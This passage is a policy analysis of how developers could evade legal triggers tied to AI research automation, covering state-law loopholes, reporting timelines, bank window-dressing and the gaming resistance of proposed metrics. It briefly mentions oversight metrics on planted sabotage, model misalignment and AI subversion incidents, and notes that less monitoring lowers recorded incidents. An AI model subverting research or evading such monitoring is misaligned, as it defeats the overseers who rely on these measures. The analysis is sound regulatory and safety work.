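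The loopholes do matter when a trigger depends on what a particular model can do. A developer could test the general version of its model and do its research with a version fine-tuned on its own code and past experiments. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the most capable version the developer uses.

The inference loophole may be more serious for research than for products. A company with a million customers can't easily use 1,000 times the normal amount of compute on each request, but it might be willing to do so for an experiment that could improve its next model. A capability test would therefore need to allow at least as much compute per task as the company's own researchers give the model.

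The tactic of using an unreleased teacher model applies most directly to research automation. A developer could keep a powerful model inside the company, have it automate the research, and release only a smaller model that is well below the threshold. A trigger limited to released models would miss the model that did the research. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to cover a student model because of its teacher could be extended to cover any model developed with the help of a system above the threshold, whether or not the developer releases that system.

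### Which companies the state laws cover

A state that adopted a research automation trigger might apply it only to developers that its existing law covers. California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical tests for which developers are covered.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in annual gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, whether directly or through intermediaries.

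The law treats fine-tuning more strictly than Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. Its compute total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", with no 15% minimum. The law does not mention distillation or inference compute.

Affiliates count towards revenue but not explicitly towards compute, which may leave a gap. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company then fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is enough for a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and each company could argue that it used only half. A court might reject this argument, since the act calls for a liberal reading that serves its purposes. The phrase "initiated the training of" might also cover a parent company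 that ordered the work.

New York's law is better worded than California's to cover work split between companies. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, defines a "person" to include a "joint venture" and any "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that trained one model in stages would fit this definition well. California's act does not define the word. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's amendments also give the Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it could use to settle such questions.

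New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A developer could avoid it by keeping a model used for research entirely outside the state, although "in part" would make this difficult for a company with researchers there.

The amendments also closed another loophole. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the original RAISE Act covered a model only if its computing cost more than $100 million and it passed 10^26 operations. A parent company that owned the chips might have charged its subsidiary a low price for them, then argued that the cost did not exceed $100 million.

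Illinois's SB 315 was signed on July 6. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, uses California's definition of an affiliate and New York's broad definition of a person. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed act kept the compute and revenue tests.

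The three laws are also unclear about contractors. Making a frontier model available to a third party normally counts as deploying it, which requires a public report on the model. California and New York make an exception if the developer does so "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", and Illinois adds "researching". A contractor could therefore use an unreleased model to help improve that same model without triggering the report. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the laws don't specify whether a contractor's use counts as internal.

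### The spending test in Ball's draft

The policy analyst Dean Ball took a different approach in a draft federal law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require a developer to publish a safety framework if its spending on AI research and development reached $1 billion "in the preceding 36 months, measured on a rolling basis and aggregated with affiliates". Another test, an average of 25 million monthly users over the previous 12 months, applies only to a separate duty to publish a specification of how a model should behave.

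| | California, New York and Illinois | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of the developer's size | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | At least $1 billion in AI research spending over 36 months |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | No test |
| What affiliates add to | Revenue | Research spending and users |
| Meaning of "control" | Not defined | 25% of votes, power to appoint most of the board, or a "controlling influence" |
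| Payments to contractors | No effect on coverage | Count as research spending |

Because Ball includes "contracted services" in research spending, outsourcing would not help a developer escape his test. In the earlier example, the group's 1,000 units cost $500 million a year. After it moves 300 of them to the contractor, it spends $350 million on its own research and $165 million on the contractor, so its counted spending rises to $515 million. Its three-year total would be well above $1 billion either way. A spending test also covers a well-funded laboratory with no products and so no revenue.

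The 25% rule would catch a joint venture between two or even four equal partners. Five partners with 20% each would fall below it, so a regulator would have to show that one of them had a "controlling influence". Developers might also dispute what counts as a contracted service. Paying a contractor to run experiments clearly qualifies, but licensing a finished training method looks more like buying a product.

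Ball's test measures how much a company spends on research, whether people or AI do the work. A research automation trigger could use his definitions to decide whose research to count, but it would need a separate measure of automation.

### Tracing the links between companies

An aggregation rule works only if the regulator can find the linked companies. New York's law requires large developers to file a statement of ownership. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer. For a publicly traded company, the minimum is 50%. The Illinois text sets the same minimums. These lists would help a regulator identify a common owner, but they leave out the developer's own subsidiaries and the contractors it hires.

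Cloud computing companies could supply some of the missing information. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari considers this kind of monitoring ready to use. But each provider sees only its own customers and nobody combines the records, so a developer that spread its work over several providers, or used its own data centres, would appear smaller in each set of records. Ansari also discusses rules requiring providers to identify the real owners of companies that buy large amounts of computing power, which would make it easier to connect affiliates.

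Software can help detect what customers are doing with the chips. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Their accuracy falls when training is spread across providers, and nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Even a perfect classifier would show only that somebody was training a model. The regulator would need the research records of the company that ran the experiment to find out whether a person or an agent had designed it.

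## Timing tests, reports and internal use

A regulator has to decide when to count research as well as whose research to count. The developer chooses when to test a model, when its researchers start using the model, when to conclude that the model has reached a threshold, and when to tell anyone. The developer can often delay these steps for an ordinary reason, such as an overworked testing team, and the delay may also postpone an expensive legal duty.

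### Four dates

In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model on day 0, and its researchers start using it on day 5. On day 40, testers find that it can do most research tasks unaided. A committee concludes on day 75 that the model has reached a threshold. The developer publishes that conclusion on day 105, when the model has already been doing research for 100 days.

If a test result triggers the duties, the developer can delay them by testing late. It could also gain by testing early, because a half-trained version will probably score lower than the finished model, and that score might stand until the next scheduled test.

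If the duties begin with internal use, their timing depends on how many people must be using the model for it to count. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* discusses a METR chart that dates Anthropic's internal models from the day "most Anthropic employees could use them". That date is sensible for a chart, but if a law adopted it, a developer could let a team of 50 run automated experiments with a new model for months before the duties applied.

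A duty that begins with public release doesn't limit internal use before then. Brinton calculated from METR's chart that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the company's capabilities index between late February and late September 2026. At Mowshowitz's rate of roughly 1.5 points a month, that is more than three months of progress. A release-based test could lag behind the models doing the research by that much. The gap doesn't show that Anthropic delayed any release to avoid a test, since companies also hold models back to check their safety. Brinton would bar companies from using unreleased models for their own research, which would remove the gap.

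If the duties begin when the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold, the committee can always delay them by asking for more evidence. When the evidence is as uncertain as METR's estimate of a 1.3- to 3-fold speed-up, that request would often be reasonable. The publication date matters most when someone outside the company has to act on the news, such as a regulator that can't inspect a model's safeguards until it knows the model exists.

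### Reading the figure on one day

Even a developer that reports on schedule can choose what it does on the day of measurement. Suppose AI does 70% of a company's research for the first 80 days of a 90-day quarter and 40% for the last 10. A reading on the last day gives 40%. The average over the quarter is

(80 × 70 + 10 × 40) / 90 = 66.7%

With a threshold of 50%, the company is below the trigger on the last-day reading but well above it on the average. It may have lost very little research, because its agents can run the postponed experiments in the first days of the next quarter.

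If the share is h on normal days and l on the t days when the company lowers it, the average over T days is

h − (h − l) × t / T

To bring this average below 50%, the company would have to keep the share at 40% for more than 60 of the 90 days. The lower average would then largely reflect a real drop in automation that lasted most of the quarter.

Averaging a few readings helps much less if the company knows the dates. In the table, the second company lowers its share to 40% only on the last day of each 30-day month.

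| Measurement | Low for the last 10 days | Low for the last day of each month |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-end reading | 40% | 40% |
| Average of three month-end readings | 60% | 40% |
| Average of all 90 days | 66.7% | 69% |

A daily average that gives every day the same weight can understate how much of the work agents did. Suppose agents do 70% of the work on 64 weekdays and none on 26 weekend days, when a few people run a handful of experiments. The average of the daily shares is 49.8%, just below the threshold, although agents did nearly 70% of the quarter's work. A rule can prevent this by dividing the work agents did over the whole quarter by the total work done in it.

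### Banks at the end of the year

International banking rules provide good evidence that firms adjust to a known measurement date. Under a framework for global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, regulators score the largest banks on 13 indicators of how much damage their failure would do, then use the scores to sort them into buckets. A bank that moves up a bucket must fund an extra 0.5% to 1% of its risk-weighted assets with capital that can absorb losses, such as shareholders' money. Most of the indicators use values from only the last day of the bank's financial year.

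*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tested whether banks shrink for the year-end date. It used quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 large banks in 16 jurisdictions and focused on over-the-counter derivatives, which are financial contracts that two parties agree directly instead of through an exchange. It measured how far each bank's derivatives at year-end fell below the average of the quarters before and after.

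A fall at year-end is weak evidence by itself, because markets are quiet over the holidays and other rules also use year-end figures. Naylor and colleagues therefore compared banks that expected to be just below a bucket threshold with banks above or far from one. The first group had the most to gain from a slightly lower score. The two groups behaved similarly before the extra capital requirements began in 2016. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold cut their year-end derivatives significantly more than the others.

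The estimated effect was about €30 trillion, around half of the total year-end fall. This is the contracts' notional value, the sum used to calculate payments, and is far more than the banks stood to lose. In a later summary, Naylor, Corrias and Welz put the effect at 3% to 5% of the global total. They found a similar but less reliable pattern in repos, a form of short-term lending.

The temporary cuts appear to have changed how some banks were regulated. In a 2023 study cited by Naylor and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues estimated that lower year-end scores reduced capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and that three avoided G-SIB status altogether.

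In March 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, proposed in *Global systemically important banks* to replace the year-end values with averages over the year. It preferred daily averages, which it thought would "negate any window-dressing incentives". Banks would still report only once a year. The proposed start date was January 1, 2027, after a transitional year in which banks would report both figures. Indicators that already total activity over the year, such as payments, would not change. The committee also warned that if only some indicators used daily averages, banks might adjust the others instead.

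Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the proposal did not rest on "robust evidence" of window-dressing. The comparison between banks near and far from a threshold is strong evidence against that objection for derivatives, but weaker for repos. There is also evidence that averaging reduces window-dressing. Under another rule, which limits banks' borrowing, EU banks could calculate their position from quarter-end figures, while banks in some other places had to average their daily figures. A 2022 study by Aldasoro and colleagues, also cited by Naylor and colleagues, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than the others did.

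Banks can shrink quickly because they trade these contracts in busy markets. An AI developer could just as easily leave its agents' experiments in a queue for ten days, but the banking studies can't show whether any developer would.

### Anthropic's reporting calendar

Under Anthropic's policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication.

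A model that goes into internal use the day after a coverage date might not appear in a regular report for about seven months, because Anthropic could publish the report for that date 30 days later and the next one six months after that. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff could write a thorough report without adding very recent changes at short notice. That is an ordinary reason for a gap, and shortening the gap could make the reports worse.

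Off-cycle updates are meant to cover the time between reports. For an internal model, Anthropic promises an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly greater than those the company has already analysed in public. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, so Anthropic could take 60 days to decide, publish on day 90 of the model's use, and still meet the commitment.

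The regular reports depend on the same judgement. They cover every public model, but they have to include an internal model only if Anthropic has determined by the time of publication that its risks are significantly greater. The policy narrows this discretion by automatically including any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company could avoid meeting the "fully" autonomous condition by adding a brief human approval. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must also review that decision in its next report and consider whether it still seems reasonable. A regulator could ask for the same review and require it to include dates.

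Not every testing delay should be treated as gaming. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy, and said the extra time had let its teams improve their elicitation. Better elicitation usually raises a model's score, which a company trying to stay below a threshold would not want. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, although this also allowed it to delay them longer.

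The 2024 policy also required a new assessment if effective computing power had grown fourfold, even if six months had not passed. A trigger could use a similar pair of conditions, so that a developer making unusually fast progress would have to test sooner.

### The 15-day and 72-hour limits

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours. How strict a deadline is can depend as much on which event starts the clock as on the time allowed.

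Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025, the developer had 72 hours from learning of the incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had happened. Suppose an engineer sees strong signs of an incident on day 0, and an internal investigation confirms it on day 20. If discovery means confirmation, the 15-day report is due on day 35. A 72-hour report that runs from reasonable belief is due on day 3.

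Both deadlines apply to incidents, so an increase in research automation doesn't start either one. The starting point for a research automation trigger would also be harder to define. An incident usually happens at a particular time, but the share of research done by AI may drift past 50% over several weeks, with some readings above that level and some below. A deadline that runs from "discovery" would leave the company to decide which reading counted. A law could instead start the count at the end of the first 30-day period in which the average exceeds the threshold, even if nobody at the company has checked it.

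### Waiting 14 days to use a new model

A rule can also delay internal use. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would try this as an experiment. Whenever Anthropic finishes a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei proposes that legislation require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and let an agency extend it.

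The wait is voluntary and separate from Anthropic's main safety policy. The policy's web page, which Anthropic updated on December 2, still listed the July version as the latest.

The rule is clear for a model that finishes training on one day and never changes. But developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep improving it after its first use. If a developer has a usable checkpoint on March 1 and finishes the model on March 20, a 14-day wait that starts with the checkpoint ends on March 15, before the model is finished. A wait that starts on March 20 ends on April 3. If every later change restarted the wait, the developer would have a reason to delay even small safety fixes.

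The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by annawang (2026), offers a more exact starting point. For each checkpoint, a developer would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the developer could not file one checkpoint and then use another. The developer could keep training during the wait, and in an emergency the auditor could release one named checkpoint early.

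A developer could also avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps. Suppose a rule requires a wait for any model more than 3 points better than the previous one on some capability scale, and the developer releases a 2-point upgrade to its researchers every month. No upgrade has to wait, but after a year the model is 24 points better. The post avoids this by comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed a wait, so the second upgrade is 4 points ahead and has to wait.

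The phrase "advances the frontier" also leaves open which models to compare. A model that is Anthropic's best but behind a rival's would speed up Anthropic's research without advancing the industry's frontier. The result also depends on the scale used to compare models. Anthropic's Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5 on a broad index but much better at diagnosing research problems, so a broad index might exempt the kind of model the wait is supposed to cover.

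elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe two versions of such a rule. One requires a company to use models that are at least a certain number of months old. The other lets it use newer models, provided they are no more capable than those it trained that long ago. With an age limit, a company could retrain an old model and argue that it kept its original date. A capability limit avoids that argument but depends on a test score, which the company might be able to lower.

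Testing during the wait creates another difficulty because some tests of AI research ability ask a model to do real research, such as making a small training run faster. If the model's solution works, the developer could use it in its next model without officially putting the tested model to work. The rule would have to restrict the use of test results as well as the use of the model.

A 14-day wait probably delays developers too little to make these methods very attractive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that if Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The second estimate generously assumes that the wait covers every incremental improvement, so a developer that exempted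 its small upgrades would shorten the delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly worse. Häggström reached 84 days by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, and still considered the commitment hopelessly inadequate. These forecasts are uncertain, but they suggest that a developer would have much more reason to dispute what counts as a new model under a 90-day law than under Anthropic's present experiment.

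### Continuous records and surprise measurements

An average is accurate only if the records behind it are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, recording when it ran, how much computing power it used and, for research jobs, which AI agent started it. Companies would publish a summary perhaps every two weeks, covering the whole period, and an outside auditor would check it. The logs are meant to measure how much computing power goes into making AI more capable, but they could also show how many experiments agents had launched.

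If logging is continuous, a company can't time the measurement for a day when its activity is low. It could still describe its jobs misleadingly or run them on someone else's chips, and Dean and Larsen warn that both could happen without outright deception. Logging also costs money and creates a detailed record of the company's research, which it would have to protect from theft.

Where continuous measurement is too expensive, a regulator could measure on dates that the company can't predict. In the example of the 90-day quarter, one randomly chosen day has an 11% chance of falling in the ten days when the share is 40%. If three different days are chosen at random, the chance that all of them fall in that period is about 0.1%. But a week's notice of a visit would give the company time to pause its agents. If the company keeps reliable logs, the auditor can choose the dates after the quarter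 ends, when the company could change the result only by falsifying the records.

Surprise measurements require people with access to the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that in September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access to training, testing and deployment similar to that of employees. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, cautions that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need. Evaluators who work inside a company could notice that researchers had started using a new model weeks before anybody tested it. They would be less useful if they had to book each visit.

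It is harder to check when a company reaches its conclusion, because no log records when a committee should have decided. A law could count the deadline from when the company knew or should have known that it had crossed the threshold. With a 30-day deadline, the model in the opening example would give these results.

| Event that starts the deadline | Day it happens | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use begins | 5 | Day 35 |
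| A careful company would have tested the model | 20 (assumed) | Day 50 |
| Testers find that it can do most research tasks | 40 | Day 70 |
| The committee reaches its conclusion | 75 | Day 105 |

A "should have known" rule would move the deadline from day 105 to day 70 or earlier, and the company would gain nothing by leaving the model untested. But somebody would have to decide afterwards what a careful company would have done by day 20. A new model's abilities can look obvious in hindsight, and honest staff might spend weeks working out whether a high score came from real ability or from cheating. A fixed limit on the time between first internal use and the first full test would make that judgment matter less, and the company could ask for an extension in advance if its testers needed more time.

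## Which metrics are hard to game

A strict deadline for testing a new model achieves little if the developer can lower the result without changing its research. Four questions help to identify the metrics that make this difficult:

- How much real research would the developer have to give up to move the metric?
- Does the developer need an accurate figure for its own decisions?
- Does anyone outside the company have a second record to compare it with?
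- Will the metric still work when AI systems are much more capable?

The headcount on the French tax form was a weak metric by these standards, because a firm could understate it without cutting staff and used other records to run its payroll. Only a second set of records exposed the errors.

### Why measures fail under pressure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal differ somewhat even when nobody cheats. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. The amount of code engineers produce is a similarly rough guide to research automation. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as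 in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. The company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

The extremal form occurs when a measure moves outside the range in which it used to work. A test of two-hour coding tasks may track research ability well until models can do all the tasks. *Embedded Agency* warns that this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sudden.

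*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two forms. In the causal form, the measure and the goal are related, but changing the measure may not change the goal. For example, companies that automate their research may spend a larger share of their budget on chips, but a company can lower that share by raising staff pay, without automating any less. In the adversarial form, somebody games the measure on purpose.

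Asking how much research a developer must give up to lower a metric helps reveal causal failures. Adversarial failures are harder for a developer to cause if it needs the true figure itself or an outsider can check it. Regressional errors would remain even if every developer were honest, though a regulator could reduce them by averaging several measurements.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. A research automation metric could do harm if companies lowered their figures by moving experiments to places with less monitoring. The result also suggests that auditors can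 do a lot of good by ruling out the largest errors, even if they can't remove every small one.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem in 1991, in a model where a worker divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for results on the measurable tasks, the worker neglects the others. Schools that pay teachers according to test scores, for example, may get more test practice and less other teaching. A flat wage can work better, even if the employer can measure one of the tasks perfectly. Anthropic's count of code is more informative because, it says, "we don't reward people for how many lines of code they write".

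A trigger that covered only some kinds of automated work could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 agents, which together are worth $50 million a year to it if they write code or $45 million if they plan experiments. If the trigger counts only agents that write code, the developer can move them all to planning. It gives up $5 million a year to avoid duties that cost $100 million, and just as many agents are doing research as before. Lawmakers could measure every task to which a developer could move its agents, or attach only light duties to a metric that covers a few of those tasks.

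### The 14 proposed metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking research automation and its effects. They intended the metrics to inform companies, governments and researchers, and did not propose any as a legal trigger. They warned that companies might understate their automation "for fear of government intervention", and suggested that independent organisations help corroborate the results.

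Ten of the metrics indicate how much research AI does or could do. The other four concern human oversight: whether it would detect sabotage, how misaligned the models are, how many defects their work contains, and how often they try to subvert the research. These four would be poor triggers for research automation. A company could record fewer subversion incidents by monitoring its agents less, which would make the research more dangerous.

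The feasibility ratings in the table come from Chan and colleagues, who did not rate resistance to gaming. The last two columns are a separate analysis based on the four questions above and the assumption that the company does the measuring.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility (Chan and colleagues) | Cheapest way to get a more favourable figure (analysis) | Resistance to gaming (analysis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
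| Tests | Performance on AI research tasks, including time horizons | High | Choose different tasks | Low |
| Tests | Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Recruit stronger people for comparison | Low |
| Tests | Detection of planted sabotage | Low to moderate | Plant sabotage that is easy to find | Low |
| Tests | Misalignment | High | Use tests that the model recognises | Low |
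| Tests | Compute-efficiency gains | Moderate to high | Measure at a small scale | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Change the questions or participants | Low |
| Surveys | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | Describe AI recommendations as background analysis | Low |
| Operational records | Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Relabel their activities | Moderate |
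| Operational records | Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Look for fewer defects | Low |
| Operational records | Subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Monitor less | Low |
| Organisational data | Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Give other staff research titles | Moderate |
| Organisational data | Distribution of computing use | Moderate to high | Mislabel jobs or use outside chips | Moderate, or high with strong auditing |
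| Organisational data | Capital share of research spending | High | Change how chips are priced or depreciated | Moderate |
| Organisational data | AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Require approvals that staff give automatically | Low on paper, moderate for enforced settings |

A metric can be hard to game and still measure automation poorly. The number of researchers is fairly easy to check against payroll, but Chan and colleagues expect that it could stay high or rise before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. They also point out that if choosing the direction of research were the last task left to people, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

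### Time horizons

METR's time horizon looks suitable for a legal threshold because it measures a model's ability by how long the work would take a human. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, even as the capabilities most relevant to AI research became harder to measure.

Part of the difficulty is that research requires judgement, which no program can score automatically. METR's update included tasks of this kind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year ago, models were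 clearly below the bar on evaluation design, but METR calls newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Epoch AI found a similar imbalance when it examined whether AI capabilities had accelerated. The three metrics that showed acceleration mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to improve. Epoch AI cautioned that other abilities may not have accelerated as much. A trigger based only on checkable tasks could therefore fire while AI still lacked the judgement to direct research. Using only judgement tasks instead would make the result depend heavily on who graded them.

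Very long tasks are also hard to calibrate, because somebody has to do them without AI to establish how long they take. If the models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow by about 47% while the first person completes a two-month task.

Errors in these human times can shift the result considerably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay from understating a time horizon by a factor of 2.3 would be

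3.6 × log₂(2.3) ≈ 4.3 months

A tenfold increase in a time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required a new review after every tenfold increase would sometimes require one after very little progress.

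The choice of tasks can matter far more than any of this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on the real work that AI does inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. If so, a developer could switch from benchmarks to its own messy tasks and honestly report a much lower figure. At the same doubling time, a 33-fold reduction would delay a trigger by about 18 months.

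Changing the tasks is thus the easiest way for a developer to lower a time horizon without giving up any research. A time horizon can also fall without any intent to game it, for example when a tester replaces easy tasks with more realistic ones. Outsiders can check the figure for public models but usually not for internal ones. If an independent tester had access to those models and controlled a fixed set of tasks, the developer would have much less choice in how the time horizon is measured, but the tester would have to keep adding harder tasks.

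### Staff surveys

A staff survey is easy to run and just as easy to influence. A developer can lower the result by changing the wording, the answer options or the sample, all of which METR (2026) criticised or questioned in Anthropic's 16-person survey. The developer can do this without changing its research, and outsiders have no other record of what employees think to check the result against.

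Chan and colleagues describe two ways in which reported gains could shrink as automation grows, even if nobody is trying to game the metric. Staff may get used to AI tools and expect more from them before calling the help significant. They may also stop mentioning tasks that AI has taken over. For example, an engineer might have spent half of each week writing code that AI now writes. If a survey asks how much AI speeds up the engineer's present work, which is mostly meetings and planning, the engineer could truthfully answer "very little".

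Chan and colleagues suggest having an outside organisation run surveys using a standard protocol. That would prevent a company from adjusting the questions, but the answers would still be subjective. Surveys seem more useful for deciding what to investigate next than for deciding whether expensive duties apply.

### Researchers' time

Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what researchers are doing on their screens. Companies would report the average share of time researchers spend on activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work. It would be strong evidence of automation if researchers spent much less time doing research themselves and much more time directing and checking AI systems.

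The easiest way for a developer to lower the figure would be to relabel activities, for example by recording the review of AI-written code as ordinary debugging. This would be harder if an outside organisation supplied the software and the categories. The developer could instead change the behaviour itself by making researchers write more code by hand, but that would slow its work. Shifting company priorities can also change how researchers spend their time, and the software doesn't record thinking they do away from their computers. Employees may also object to the monitoring.

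The share of time researchers spend directing and checking AI could fail as a metric at very high levels of automation. Suppose researchers spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on these tasks, or 75% of their time. A new system then takes over 20 of those hours, and the researchers use the time to read papers and attend meetings. Their share falls to 25% because AI is doing more of the work. A low share could therefore mean either very little automation or almost complete automation. A regulator could tell which by looking at how much computing power the AI agents use per researcher.

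### Computing use

A company that replaces researchers with agents will need a lot of computing power to run them. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the computing power used for internal inference, meaning the company's own use of its models, and comparing it with the amount used to serve customers. This comparison helps separate automation from the company's general growth. But if customer demand doubles while the company's own use stays the same, the ratio of internal to external use halves even though research hasn't changed. More efficient models can also reduce the computing power used internally while doing the same amount of work.

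Companies need accurate records of their computing because it is one of their largest costs and they must plan big training runs months ahead. Cloud providers may hold a second record. To reduce the computing it actually uses for research, a developer would have to stop agents or experiments. But it could lower the reported amount much more easily, by recording agents' research as customer service or running it on chips outside the records.

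Dean and Larsen designed their system of computing logs partly to deal with these tactics, although their main measure is the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustrative disclosure, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to other research. They count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so a company couldn't exclude such an experiment by labeling it as safety research.

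Each disclosure would include descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. If a fraction q of that computing actually belonged to capabilities research, the chance of selecting at least one such project would be

1 − (1 − q)^30

The check is better at catching large errors than small ones. The chance of catching the error is 96% if 10% is in the wrong category, but 45% if only 2% is. The check also works only if a reader can recognise the problem from the description.

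Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. With that margin, a reading of 64% could show that a company was above a 50% threshold, but a reading of 52% could not. Nobody has yet tested the estimate on a developer with an incentive to avoid expensive legal duties.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that auditors need to check both whether the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and whether there are other chips they can't see. A company could also do its research through another company's public model, or through its own public product, so that agents' experiments looked like customer use. The logs are therefore hardest to game when regulators can compare them with records from chip suppliers,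 cloud providers and other developers.

### Capital share of research spending

One metric is the percentage of all research spending that goes to computing. As AI takes over work from people, this percentage should rise and the percentage spent on wages should fall. Chan and colleagues consider the metric highly feasible to measure because companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes.

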